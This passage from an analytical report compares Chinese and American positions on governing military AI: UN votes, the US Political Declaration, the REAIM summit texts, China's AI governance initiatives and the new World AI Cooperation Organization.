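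The United States voted no for much the same reason. Its delegate said that the United States strongly supported the expert group, that parts of the resolution did not reflect what the CCW had agreed, and that the New York consultations "were not helpful" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025). The two governments voted differently but agreed that the CCW should lead. At least on autonomous weapons, disagreement about the forum would not keep them from talking to each other.

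### Which part of the UN China prefers

The General Assembly is the UN's most representative body. The CCW is a separate treaty that the UN services, and more than sixty UN members have not joined it. China withheld its support when a large majority used the Assembly to press the CCW's parties towards negotiations, so it is too simple to say that China prefers the UN as such.

The abstention also fits poorly with some of China's own arguments. In its October 2025 statement, China called for an equal right for all countries to take part in conventional arms control, a stronger voice for developing countries, and support for the UN as "the main channel". These are good arguments for the Assembly, where countries outside the CCW can vote.

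China could reply that a rule on weapons would achieve little without the states that build them, and that consensus keeps those states in the negotiations. It could add that parallel talks in Geneva and New York might produce two incompatible definitions. Both arguments are reasonable. Critics suspect that the aim is simply to prevent a treaty. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch wrote that a handful of major military powers had exploited the consensus rule to block proposals for one. An abstention is consistent with all of these motives, so the votes do not show which one matters more in Beijing.

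China accepts majority votes on texts it drafts itself. At the end of October 2026, the First Committee voted through a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. It was the fourth that China had submitted since 2021, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The resolution calls for a stronger UN role and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. In early December, the full Assembly adopted it by a vote that Chinese state broadcaster CGTN called overwhelming in *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry used the occasion to criticise barriers in science and technology. A majority vote suits China when the subject is access to technology and most developing countries are on its side.

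China has handled weapons in space similarly. China and Russia sponsor an Assembly resolution on transparency in space, which passed by 173 votes to 3 in December 2025. But they took their draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. On both subjects, China has used the Assembly to build support for principles and has looked to a consensus body for anything that might legally restrict its weapons.

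No treaty body deals with crisis communication or the testing of decision-support software, so China has no consensus forum on those subjects to protect from the General Assembly or from direct talks with the United States.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its resolution on nuclear command, the General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United States, unlike China, voted against the resolution, even though the two countries' presidents had agreed a year earlier that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

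The American vote was less of a reversal than it looks, because the presidents spoke about only one decision. The Assembly's demand also covers everything around that decision, such as the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders, where armed forces may want more automation. The administration in Washington had also changed, and Klare relates the vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

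None of this supports the exclusion reading, since it was the United States, not China, that accepted a principle in a private channel but refused a broader version of it in a public one. This also shows why Assembly votes are a poor guide to what two governments might agree between themselves.

### What China told the Secretary-General in 2025

In its 2024 resolution on military AI, the Assembly invited governments to send Guterres their views. China published its reply in April 2025 as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It begins with five principles:

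1. Prudence. All countries, and major countries in particular, should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or undermine the legitimate security interests of others. They should avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation and prevent an arms race.
2. A people-centred approach. Humans bear the final responsibility, and weapon systems must be under human control.
3. AI for good. Military uses should help to maintain peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties.
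4. Agile governance. States should assess risks in advance, train their personnel and limit proliferation, without hindering innovation or peaceful uses.
5. Multilateralism. States should support the UN "in fulfilling its due role", welcome inclusive platforms for discussion, and build rules on broad participation and extensive consensus.

Three proposals follow:

1. Clear guidelines. States should give security and development equal weight, respect the UN Charter, and make sure that AI does not become a tool of invasion or hegemony. China offers further exchanges on its people-centred approach.
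2. Better governance measures. States should set up a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and each should improve its own laws, ethical guidelines and training according to its national conditions.
3. More international cooperation. States should hold open and inclusive dialogue, coordinate their policies and help one another build capacity.

Most of this is general enough for any government to accept, but the proposal on testing has more substance. Under a system based on risk levels, a program that plans supply routes might need only a light check, while software that ranks targets would have to pass a demanding one. The system would therefore cover the decision-support software that the CCW leaves out. But China leaves domestic rules to each country's "national conditions", so the same software could count as high-risk in one country and moderate in another. American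 and Chinese specialists who wanted to compare test results would first have to work out how their countries' risk levels correspond.

China repeated its 2021 warning about miscalculation but proposed no practical measures against it, such as a crisis line, accident notices or inspections. On the four steps of safety exchange, it offered only shared principles and an opening for specialists to discuss testing.

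China did not ask for a treaty on military AI as a whole or say that the subject belonged exclusively to the UN. A private exchange with Washington would hardly count as an inclusive platform, but it could fall under the "dialogue and exchange" that China recommends in its third proposal. The document offers little support for the exclusion reading. It does provide a way to check the channelling reading. If China's preference influences bilateral talks, phrases such as "people-centred" and "major countries" should appear in Chinese statements about those talks.

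### The Geneva exchanges of 2026

In its 2025 resolution on military AI, the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which diplomats planned for June. All states could take part, along with international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. They were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and new proposals for rules, and next steps. The UN's disarmament office would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. The estimated cost was about $78,000, mostly for conference services such as interpretation.

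The First Committee approved the paragraph creating the exchanges by 148 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Russia argued that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. It also predicted a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where, it said, a limited number of states had restated well-known positions. That concern is reasonable, because informal meetings don't have to produce a result.

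The American objection was about the UN itself. The delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States feared that the resolution would start a process leading to a global regime with central control over AI and American forces. That fear was out of proportion to a three-day meeting that could decide nothing, though the sponsors had deliberately left open where the process would end.

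China voted for the resolution, which created exchanges close to the inclusive platforms that China had asked for in its submission. On military AI in general, the United States, not China, refused to take part in a UN process because of the forum. The US delegate said, according to the transcript, that the United States welcomed engagement with other nations "outside" the UN. Direct talks with China would meet that condition, and China's votes and submission contain no objection to such talks.

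### The paired resolutions on civilian AI in 2024

The two governments had supported each other's AI resolutions in the Assembly not long before. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, by consensus (王 2026, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, in Chinese). The United States had drafted the resolution, which promotes safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, 78/311, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. It also passed by consensus, and the United States was among its more than 140 co-sponsors.

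There is some reason to think the UN was serving as a channel between the United States and China. Each government co-sponsored the other's proposal within little more than three months, while they disagreed about most questions of technology. The United States gained Chinese support for its language on safe and trustworthy systems, and China gained American support for a programme aimed at the developing world. China's willingness to support an American text also suggests that it cares more about where a proposal is discussed than about who wrote it.

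The two resolutions are better evidence of a good diplomatic climate than of a working channel between the United States and China, because such a channel has to provide something the two governments need from each other. Both resolutions concerned only civilian AI, both had far more than a hundred other sponsors, and neither required the United States or China to disclose anything or change what it was doing. When the two governments wanted to discuss the risks of AI with each other that spring, their delegations met directly in Geneva in May, outside any UN body. On the scale of safety exchange, the resolutions would reach the first step at most.

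The consensus on civilian AI did not last. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and addressed support for the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union thought it prejudged a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure. American hostility to the UN cannot by itself explain the vote, since so many American allies opposed the draft for their own reasons.

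## The American declaration of 2023 that China did not join

In February 2023, nearly three years before it voted against the UN resolutions on military AI, the United States published its own standards and invited other governments to adopt them. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February, the last day of the first REAIM summit. She hoped for an international consensus on responsible behaviour and a lower risk of inadvertent conflict, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). Officials also wanted to show a "contrast" with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China". One complained that neither country had said publicly what procedures it used to make its military AI safe. The complaint had some basis, since China's 2021 paper contained principles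 but no procedures.

Jenkins said at the summit that any interested country could join, so China was free to endorse a text that American officials had introduced partly as a criticism of China. Javadi and Onderco (2024) write in *What does global military AI governance need?* that the launch surprised the summit's organisers. They think the summit's own statement left out the American text partly to keep China's support.

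### From twelve practices to ten measures

The twelve practices in the February version built on existing Pentagon and NATO principles, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law. The main addition was that humans should control all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022. By October 2023 the State Department had not announced any endorsers.

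The revised text of November 2023 has ten measures and omits the earlier nuclear commitment. That commitment was dropped before any other country publicly endorsed the Declaration, so it cannot explain why China stayed out afterwards. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the United States to seek agreement on the commitment again.

The measures apply even to payroll software, as Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain. (Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the text.) An army that applied them to target-ranking software would take roughly these steps:

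1. It would define what the software is for, such as ranking vehicles but not people, and design it for that use.
2. Lawyers would check that the planned use complies with international humanitarian law.
3. Senior officials would oversee development and deployment, because mistakes could kill people. The Pentagon's own directive usually requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding.
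4. Developers would document their methods and data so that the army's specialists could audit them, and would try to reduce unintended bias.
5. Testers would check the software's safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. If it kept learning in service, they would monitor whether its safety features had degraded.
6. Officers would learn its limits, so that they did not approve its suggestions by reflex.
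7. Engineers would build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and to switch the software off.

Endorsing the Declaration would not open a country's software to foreigners, since only its own defence personnel need to be able to audit it. Each government also decides for itself how much testing is "appropriate" and how much information to publish, and nobody checks. Endorsement would therefore have exposed few Chinese secrets. Advocates of a treaty disliked how loose these terms were, and an official of Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration the most backward position any state had taken in years.

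### The endorsers and their meeting

Governments endorse the Declaration by making a public commitment, which they can do at any time. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. By the middle of the month, 45 countries had joined the United States (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, South China Morning Post). Counting the United States, the total reached 47 later in November (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*) and 51 in January 2024.

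The declaration's endorsers, then 54 countries, first met as a group on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 people from 60 countries took part, so at least six of those countries had not endorsed the text. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Breaking Defense reported before the meeting that delegates would compare practices and discuss tools such as the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit. The State Department wanted a conference every year, with smaller workshops and wargames in between.

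This resembles the third step of safety exchange, the sharing of testing methods, although the United States was offering material it considered safe to show dozens of governments. By staying out, China gave up a regular place in those discussions. Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab states had not endorsed the text either.

Austria sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and wants a binding treaty, yet it endorsed the Declaration and agreed to help run its working groups. Endorsers also commit to act "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, and a State Department official told Breaking Defense that the process was not an attempt to bypass the UN. A government can therefore want the UN to make the rules and still endorse the American text, so China's preference for UN forums does not fully explain its refusal.

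### The measures beside China's principles

The table compares the Declaration with the April 2025 Chinese document on military AI and the 2021 *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | Political Declaration | China's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal reviews or similar steps | New weapons must comply with international humanitarian law |
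| Intervention | Safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system | Human control of weapons, and efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time |
| Testing | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Testing and assessment according to risk |
| Training | Users understand a system's limits | Necessary training for operators |
| Responsibility | A human chain of command, with senior oversight of the riskiest systems | Humans bear final responsibility |
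| Openness | Publication of "appropriate information" | No equivalent |
| Bias | Steps to reduce unintended bias | No equivalent |
| Military advantage | No limit | Countries should not seek absolute advantage |
| Access to technology | No equivalent | Removal of artificial barriers and help for developing countries |
| Further rules | Endorsing states decide | A universal regime based on broad consensus |

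The two governments largely agree on the practices that would prevent accidents. China's language on stopping a weapon is, if anything, stronger, since the Declaration mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. The Declaration is more specific about who should do what inside a defence ministry. China could have endorsed all ten measures without contradicting its own papers, but it would have had to publish more than it usually does.

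The serious disagreement about content is over what the Declaration omits, above all China's demand for restraint in seeking military advantage. The American measures would make each country's AI more reliable but would not limit how much of it each builds. A government that thinks its rival is ahead has reason to find that insufficient, because good testing also makes the rival's forces more effective. China's objection to barriers in science and technology had also become more pointed by 2023, when the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

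China therefore seems to have refused to join partly because of the declaration's content, but more because the United States had written it. China could have endorsed the measures and stated its other demands separately, as it often does in the UN. But joining would have meant accepting standards that its main rival had adapted from US military principles, and leaving later changes to a group that the United States had assembled.

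### What Chinese officials and scholars said

China's representative at the Hague summit, Tan Jian, said countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the UN, according to CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). He also pointed to two proposals on military AI and ethics that China had submitted to the UN. The article reports no comment from Tan on the American measures, so it is evidence of China's preference for the UN but not of its view of the American text.

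A month later, the Chinese writers Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) were more direct in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua University report on trends in AI security governance. They argued that the United States was presenting itself as a model of "responsible AI" to gain influence over international rules, and placed this in a longer pattern of Western "small circles" that exclude China. In reply to the official who had complained to Defense One about Chinese secrecy, they wrote that the United States naturally regulates sooner than other countries, including its allies, because it leads in technology, management experience and use in combat. They thought accusing China on this basis made it harder for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety.

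Zhu and Su's explanation of American leadership is plausible, but it does not answer the complaint, because a country that regulates later can still say what it is doing in the meantime. Their criticism is mostly about American motives. They come closest to a substantive objection when they suspect that technologically strong states prefer rules on behaviour to limits on equipment because they want to secure their lead first.

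Analysts Wang consulted in November 2023 thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. China's support for exchanges of views in the General Assembly is consistent with that assessment. But the Declaration was a weak test of it, because the Declaration was not binding and left each government to judge its own compliance. That same week, Xi Jinping agreed to discuss the risks of AI with President Biden, so China's absence from the Declaration did not keep it from accepting direct talks.

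### Other texts outside the UN

The UN did not produce any of the texts in this table, and none is legally binding.

| Text | Led by | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | Stayed out | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed |
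| REAIM blueprint for action, September 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | Stayed out | Endorsed |
| REAIM pathways to action, February 2026 | Spain | Stayed out | Stayed out |

The call to action is the closest comparison with the Declaration because governments released both in the same city on the same day, under the same heading of "responsible" military AI. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, is a less close comparison because it addressed the risks of advanced AI in general, not military uses specifically. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), wrongly implies that China did not endorse the call to action in 2023. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China among 57 endorsers.

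These two endorsements show that China does not refuse a text merely because it comes from outside the UN. American authorship may not have been the only obstacle in 2023, however, because the call to action was also much less demanding than the American declaration. Its endorsers promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to develop national strategies, but they did not adopt ten measures for their armed forces, as the declaration's endorsers did.

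The later summits help to separate China's objections to American authorship from its objections to content. In Seoul in 2024, 60 of the 96 participating countries backed the blueprint, according to The Japan Times (2024), but China did not, even though the United States had not led the drafting. The document was more specific than its predecessor and included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Ma Shengkun, the head of the Chinese delegation, still recommended similar practices, encouraging countries to assess risks, train personnel and manage systems by grade, as Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reported.

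The Seoul wording, which covered "all actions" concerning nuclear use, was broader than the statement Xi and Biden agreed on two months later, and China may have disliked another part of the blueprint. Still, China accepted something close to what it had declined in a coalition's text when it negotiated the text with Washington, which is the opposite of what the exclusion reading predicts.

The 2026 text, from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, was even more concrete than the previous one. Its twenty principles included robust testing, legal reviews, audit trails and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Most of the 85 countries present did not sign, but the number of endorsers later rose from 35 to 45, according to the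 *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the reasons that Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave for China's absence. Jin considered "responsible use" too vague and thought the text could entrench Western dominance. Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it. Jin's explanation is unofficial but close to what Wang's analysts had said in 2023.

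China endorsed the REAIM call to action, which made general promises, but did not endorse the more concrete REAIM texts that followed, even though governments other than the United States led them. Its reluctance to accept detailed commitments would probably carry over into talks with Washington, but its objection to American authorship need not, because China would write half the text.

### The Declaration under the Trump administration

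The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Declaration, but it has stopped promoting it. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the First Committee in October, called the country the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI but did not mention the Declaration. When the United States voted against the resolution on military AI in general, its *Explanation of vote* also left out the Declaration and instead cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. If the administration wanted to revive the coalition, it would have had good reason to mention the Declaration there as an alternative to the UN process it was rejecting.

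The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explains part of the change. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes the plan's criticism that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulation. Under the plan, the administration still works with allies, but mainly by encouraging them to use American AI and adopt American export controls. It also aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

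By February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn were describing the Declaration's work on building other countries' capacity as "previously done", and they suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Michael Horowitz had worked on these policies at the Pentagon under Biden, so he has little reason to belittle the project.

Some of the Declaration's substance survives in American domestic policy. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that places responsibility for its use within the military and intelligence chains of command. Horowitz saw considerable continuity with the Biden-era approach, according to Fudan University. American officers may therefore still follow rules much like the Declaration's, whether or not American diplomats promote those rules abroad.

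The Declaration remains published and has more than fifty endorsers, but the United States is no longer recruiting more. China's absence matters less now because joining would bring it less influence and fewer opportunities to learn from others.

China still held its position after the American campaign ended. On 15 June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the UN's informal exchanges on military AI that governance should include all countries and be based on consensus, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China had called for a universal regime in 2021, before the Declaration existed, so its preference for the UN cannot be just a reaction to the American text.

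## China's own initiatives of 2023 and 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Vice President Harris named the first 32 endorsers of the United States' Declaration. China has since added a plan of action, a statement on international institutions, an arms control white paper and a new organisation in Shanghai. China chose the subject and wording in all of these, so they are a better guide to what it wants than its reactions to American or Dutch drafts.

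### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi presented the initiative in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The audience came largely from developing countries. Washington had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before, so the timing also suited a complaint about access to technology.

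Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to Guterres in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter lists agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the Biological Weapons Convention. China launched the initiative on its own platform before placing it on the UN's record, and it has followed the same order since.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven recommendations, nearly all about civilian AI. China wants developers to put people first, protect personal data and avoid discrimination. It wants companies that sell AI abroad to obey the laws and respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to. It also calls on governments to test and manage systems according to their risk, and to help poorer countries catch up.

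One sentence deals with military AI, saying that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and using it. An attitude is hard to check, and China listed no practices that would demonstrate it. Its 2021 position paper had been more specific about human control. The sentence also names no forum in which states should work out what prudence requires. But it singles out major countries, which in AI means above all the United States and China. This is the closest China comes, in a text about the equal rights of all states, to acknowledging that two of them carry most of the responsibility.

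Russia, Iran and a Chinese state reporter have all objected to the word "responsible" in other texts. This is awkward for China, which had used the word for military AI in its own initiative without defining it any better.

Mako, in the Lieber Institute article, credits the initiative with stressing human oversight of military AI, though he warns against seeing Beijing as a leading defender of humanitarian law. This credit is slightly generous, because China asks research and development organisations in general to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in a passage about explainability and data quality. The sentence on military AI does not mention human control.

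### Exclusive groups and a UN institution

Two other passages are relevant to the choice of forum. In one, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". A channel between Beijing and Washington would exclude every other country, so this passage seems at first to support the exclusion reading.

Whether an agreement with the United States would contradict China's position depends on what the two governments agreed. If they promised to warn each other when an armed drone strayed off course, no third country would lose anything, and China could sign without contradicting itself. But if they agreed to stop exporting the software that lets drones hunt in groups, buyers in Africa or Southeast Asia could call it an arrangement between two rich suppliers to keep others behind, in nearly the words China uses about American chip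 controls. China objects to measures that obstruct other countries, and few of the measures in a safety exchange would do so.

In the other passage, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The institution would coordinate work on development, security and governance. China promised to support discussions but did not propose a specific institution, and it gave no name, powers or timetable for one. Elsewhere in the text, it asked for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and respect for differences between national policies. An institution built on those terms would move slowly and could not bind any large country against its will.

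China called on all countries to exchange more information and cooperate on the technology of AI governance. It also recommended that they assess risks, discuss policy and share good practice. It did not say that cooperation should wait for the institution, and nothing in its appeal prevents two governments from starting on their own.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China published the more detailed China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The Trump administration had issued its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. The Chinese plan has thirteen points, which come to roughly this:

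1. Involve governments, companies and researchers in spreading AI.
2. Set up platforms for joint research and lower barriers to technology.
3. Apply AI in industry, health care, education, farming and other fields.
4. Build clean power, networks and data centres, and help developing countries to do the same.
5. Support open-source software and share technical documentation.
6. Share good data across borders while protecting privacy.
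7. Set standards for the energy and water that AI consumes.
8. Develop technical standards through international bodies.
9. Use reliable AI in public services and assess its safety regularly.
10. Assess risks, build systems for testing, and share information about threats to AI safety.
11. Carry out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024 on digital technology, with the UN as "the main channel".
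12. Help developing countries to train people and build capacity.
13. Bring together companies, researchers and officials from different countries.

The plan does not mention military AI, which had received a single sentence in the 2023 initiative. Yet only three months earlier, China had sent Guterres five principles and three proposals on the subject. It evidently keeps military and civilian AI apart, and the plan covers only civilian AI.

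Some of the civilian measures resemble what a military safety exchange would need. Under the tenth point, governments would share information about AI threats and develop their emergency response. Under the twelfth, leading AI countries would build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results. If a hospital in Jakarta uses a diagnostic program that a laboratory in Shanghai has already tested, Indonesia does not have to repeat the tests. But the two countries must first agree on which errors count, how many are too many, and which patients the test should include.

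American and Chinese specialists who compared tests of target-ranking software would face the same problem, and neither side would want to reveal its error rates. By offering mutual recognition in civilian AI, China accepts the principle behind the third step of safety exchange. But it has made no similar offer for military AI, and it presents mutual recognition as help for developing countries rather than as a way to reassure a rival.

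The plan also shows that China sees the UN as the main channel but supports others. China wants technical standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which are outside the UN. It also encourages think tanks and international forums to create global and regional platforms where researchers, developers and officials can stay in touch.

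### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest new initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations for it, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

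Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members: sixteen in Asia (where it counts Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. Membership had grown to 38 by mid-August.

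WAICO does not yet fully exist in law. Its founding agreement enters into force after three ratifications, as Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, explains in a commentary (Magliveras (2026)). The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. Three days later, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first state to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running. He counted 38 founding members. In early November, WAICO therefore had a seat and a signed text but still needed two more ratifications.

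According to Magliveras's reading of the agreement, Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian uses of AI. Within that limit, its members would help one another build AI capacity and match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them. They would also coordinate "governance rules and technical standards", support open-source software, and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. WAICO could thus discuss a program that schedules ambulances, but not an army's use of the same program to schedule ammunition trucks.

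The voting rules are less restrictive than those China prefers for weapons talks. A Council of all members makes the decisions, and two-thirds of the members must be present. They try for consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founding members ratified the agreement, 26 states would make a quorum and 18 of them could carry a decision. China has accepted that it could be outvoted in an organisation it proposed and hosts, though most other members have good reasons to avoid outvoting it.

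China did not need a veto in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) because it cannot restrict China's armed forces. This matches China's conduct at the United Nations in New York, where it accepts majority votes on access to technology but looks to consensus bodies for limits on weapons.

Magliveras worries about the opposite problem, too few members. With only three ratifications, two states would make a quorum, and the world organisation would work as a bilateral arrangement. He also doubts that membership will grow as fast as its promoters hope. The record so far gives this doubt some support, since signing required little of the 38 governments and only China had ratified by early November. But four months is a short time for ratifying a treaty, and many legislatures are slower than China's.

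### Whether a Chinese-hosted body fits a UN-centred position

Chinese officials see no conflict between China's own initiatives and its support for the UN. On 31 July 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said that China would consult other countries through "the broad platform of the United Nations" on major questions of AI governance, according to China Daily (2026). WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and any state may apply to join. SESEC lists support for the UN as one of its three priorities. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

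Governments also often create specialised organisations outside the UN without meaning to replace it. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. If Western governments can have such a body and still support the UN, China and its partners can too.

The same facts also support the other answer, since in 2023 China wanted the UN to discuss an international institution for AI, and in 2026 it established one by its own treaty without waiting for those discussions to produce anything. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the launch as a push to shape global governance "outside the United Nations system". Magliveras calls WAICO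 a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. He thinks the UN could hardly ignore any rules WAICO produced, and he notes suggestions that China will use it to influence UN discussions. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape common standards or simply adopt Chinese ones, since most of them have limited technical capabilities.

WAICO also shares some features with the American Declaration. In each case, one government made the proposal, chose the moment and invited the others, and the other AI superpower has not joined. Both are open to any state. China offers more in return, including 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years that Xi promised to developing countries at the launch. It has also gone further than Washington in law, with a treaty and a Council in which each member votes. But WAICO has 38 member states and the Declaration has more than fifty behind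 it, so a Chinese official would now find it harder to dismiss the Declaration as a text from a small circle.

Whether WAICO is consistent with China's preference for the UN depends on how strict that preference is. WAICO conflicts with it if China means that legitimate rules can come only from bodies open to every state under UN authority, but is broadly compatible if China means that the UN should lead while other bodies feed into it. China's phrase "the main channel" and its conduct both support the looser meaning. A government that holds the looser view would have no objection in principle to direct talks proposed by Washington, and China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States within months of signing the Shanghai agreement.

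WAICO is weaker evidence about military AI because China excluded the subject from it. The exclusion could show that China reserves military questions for the UN. It could also be practical, since many of the 38 governments want data centres and trained engineers, and some would have hesitated to join a Chinese-led organisation with a role in defence.

China's initiatives now involve competition with Washington. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The outlet is minor and the letter was a draft, so the report is weak evidence of American policy. If Washington did send it, however, membership would become a test of loyalty, and UN members would see WAICO's proposals as Chinese from the start.

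### The Global Governance Initiative and the arms control white paper

The Global Governance Initiative has a similar name to the AI initiative of 2023 but covers much more. Xi announced it on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, and its partners. It is based on five ideas: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical results. China argued that existing institutions gave developing countries too little voice, that the UN had lost authority, and that AI, cyberspace and outer space lacked adequate governance. It proposed strengthening the UN rather than replacing it.

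The initiative contains no rule on military AI, but Chinese diplomats present more specific proposals under it, as they did in their 2025 paper for the CCW. In June 2026 the government expanded on the same ideas in a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, and promoted WAICO at the press conference.

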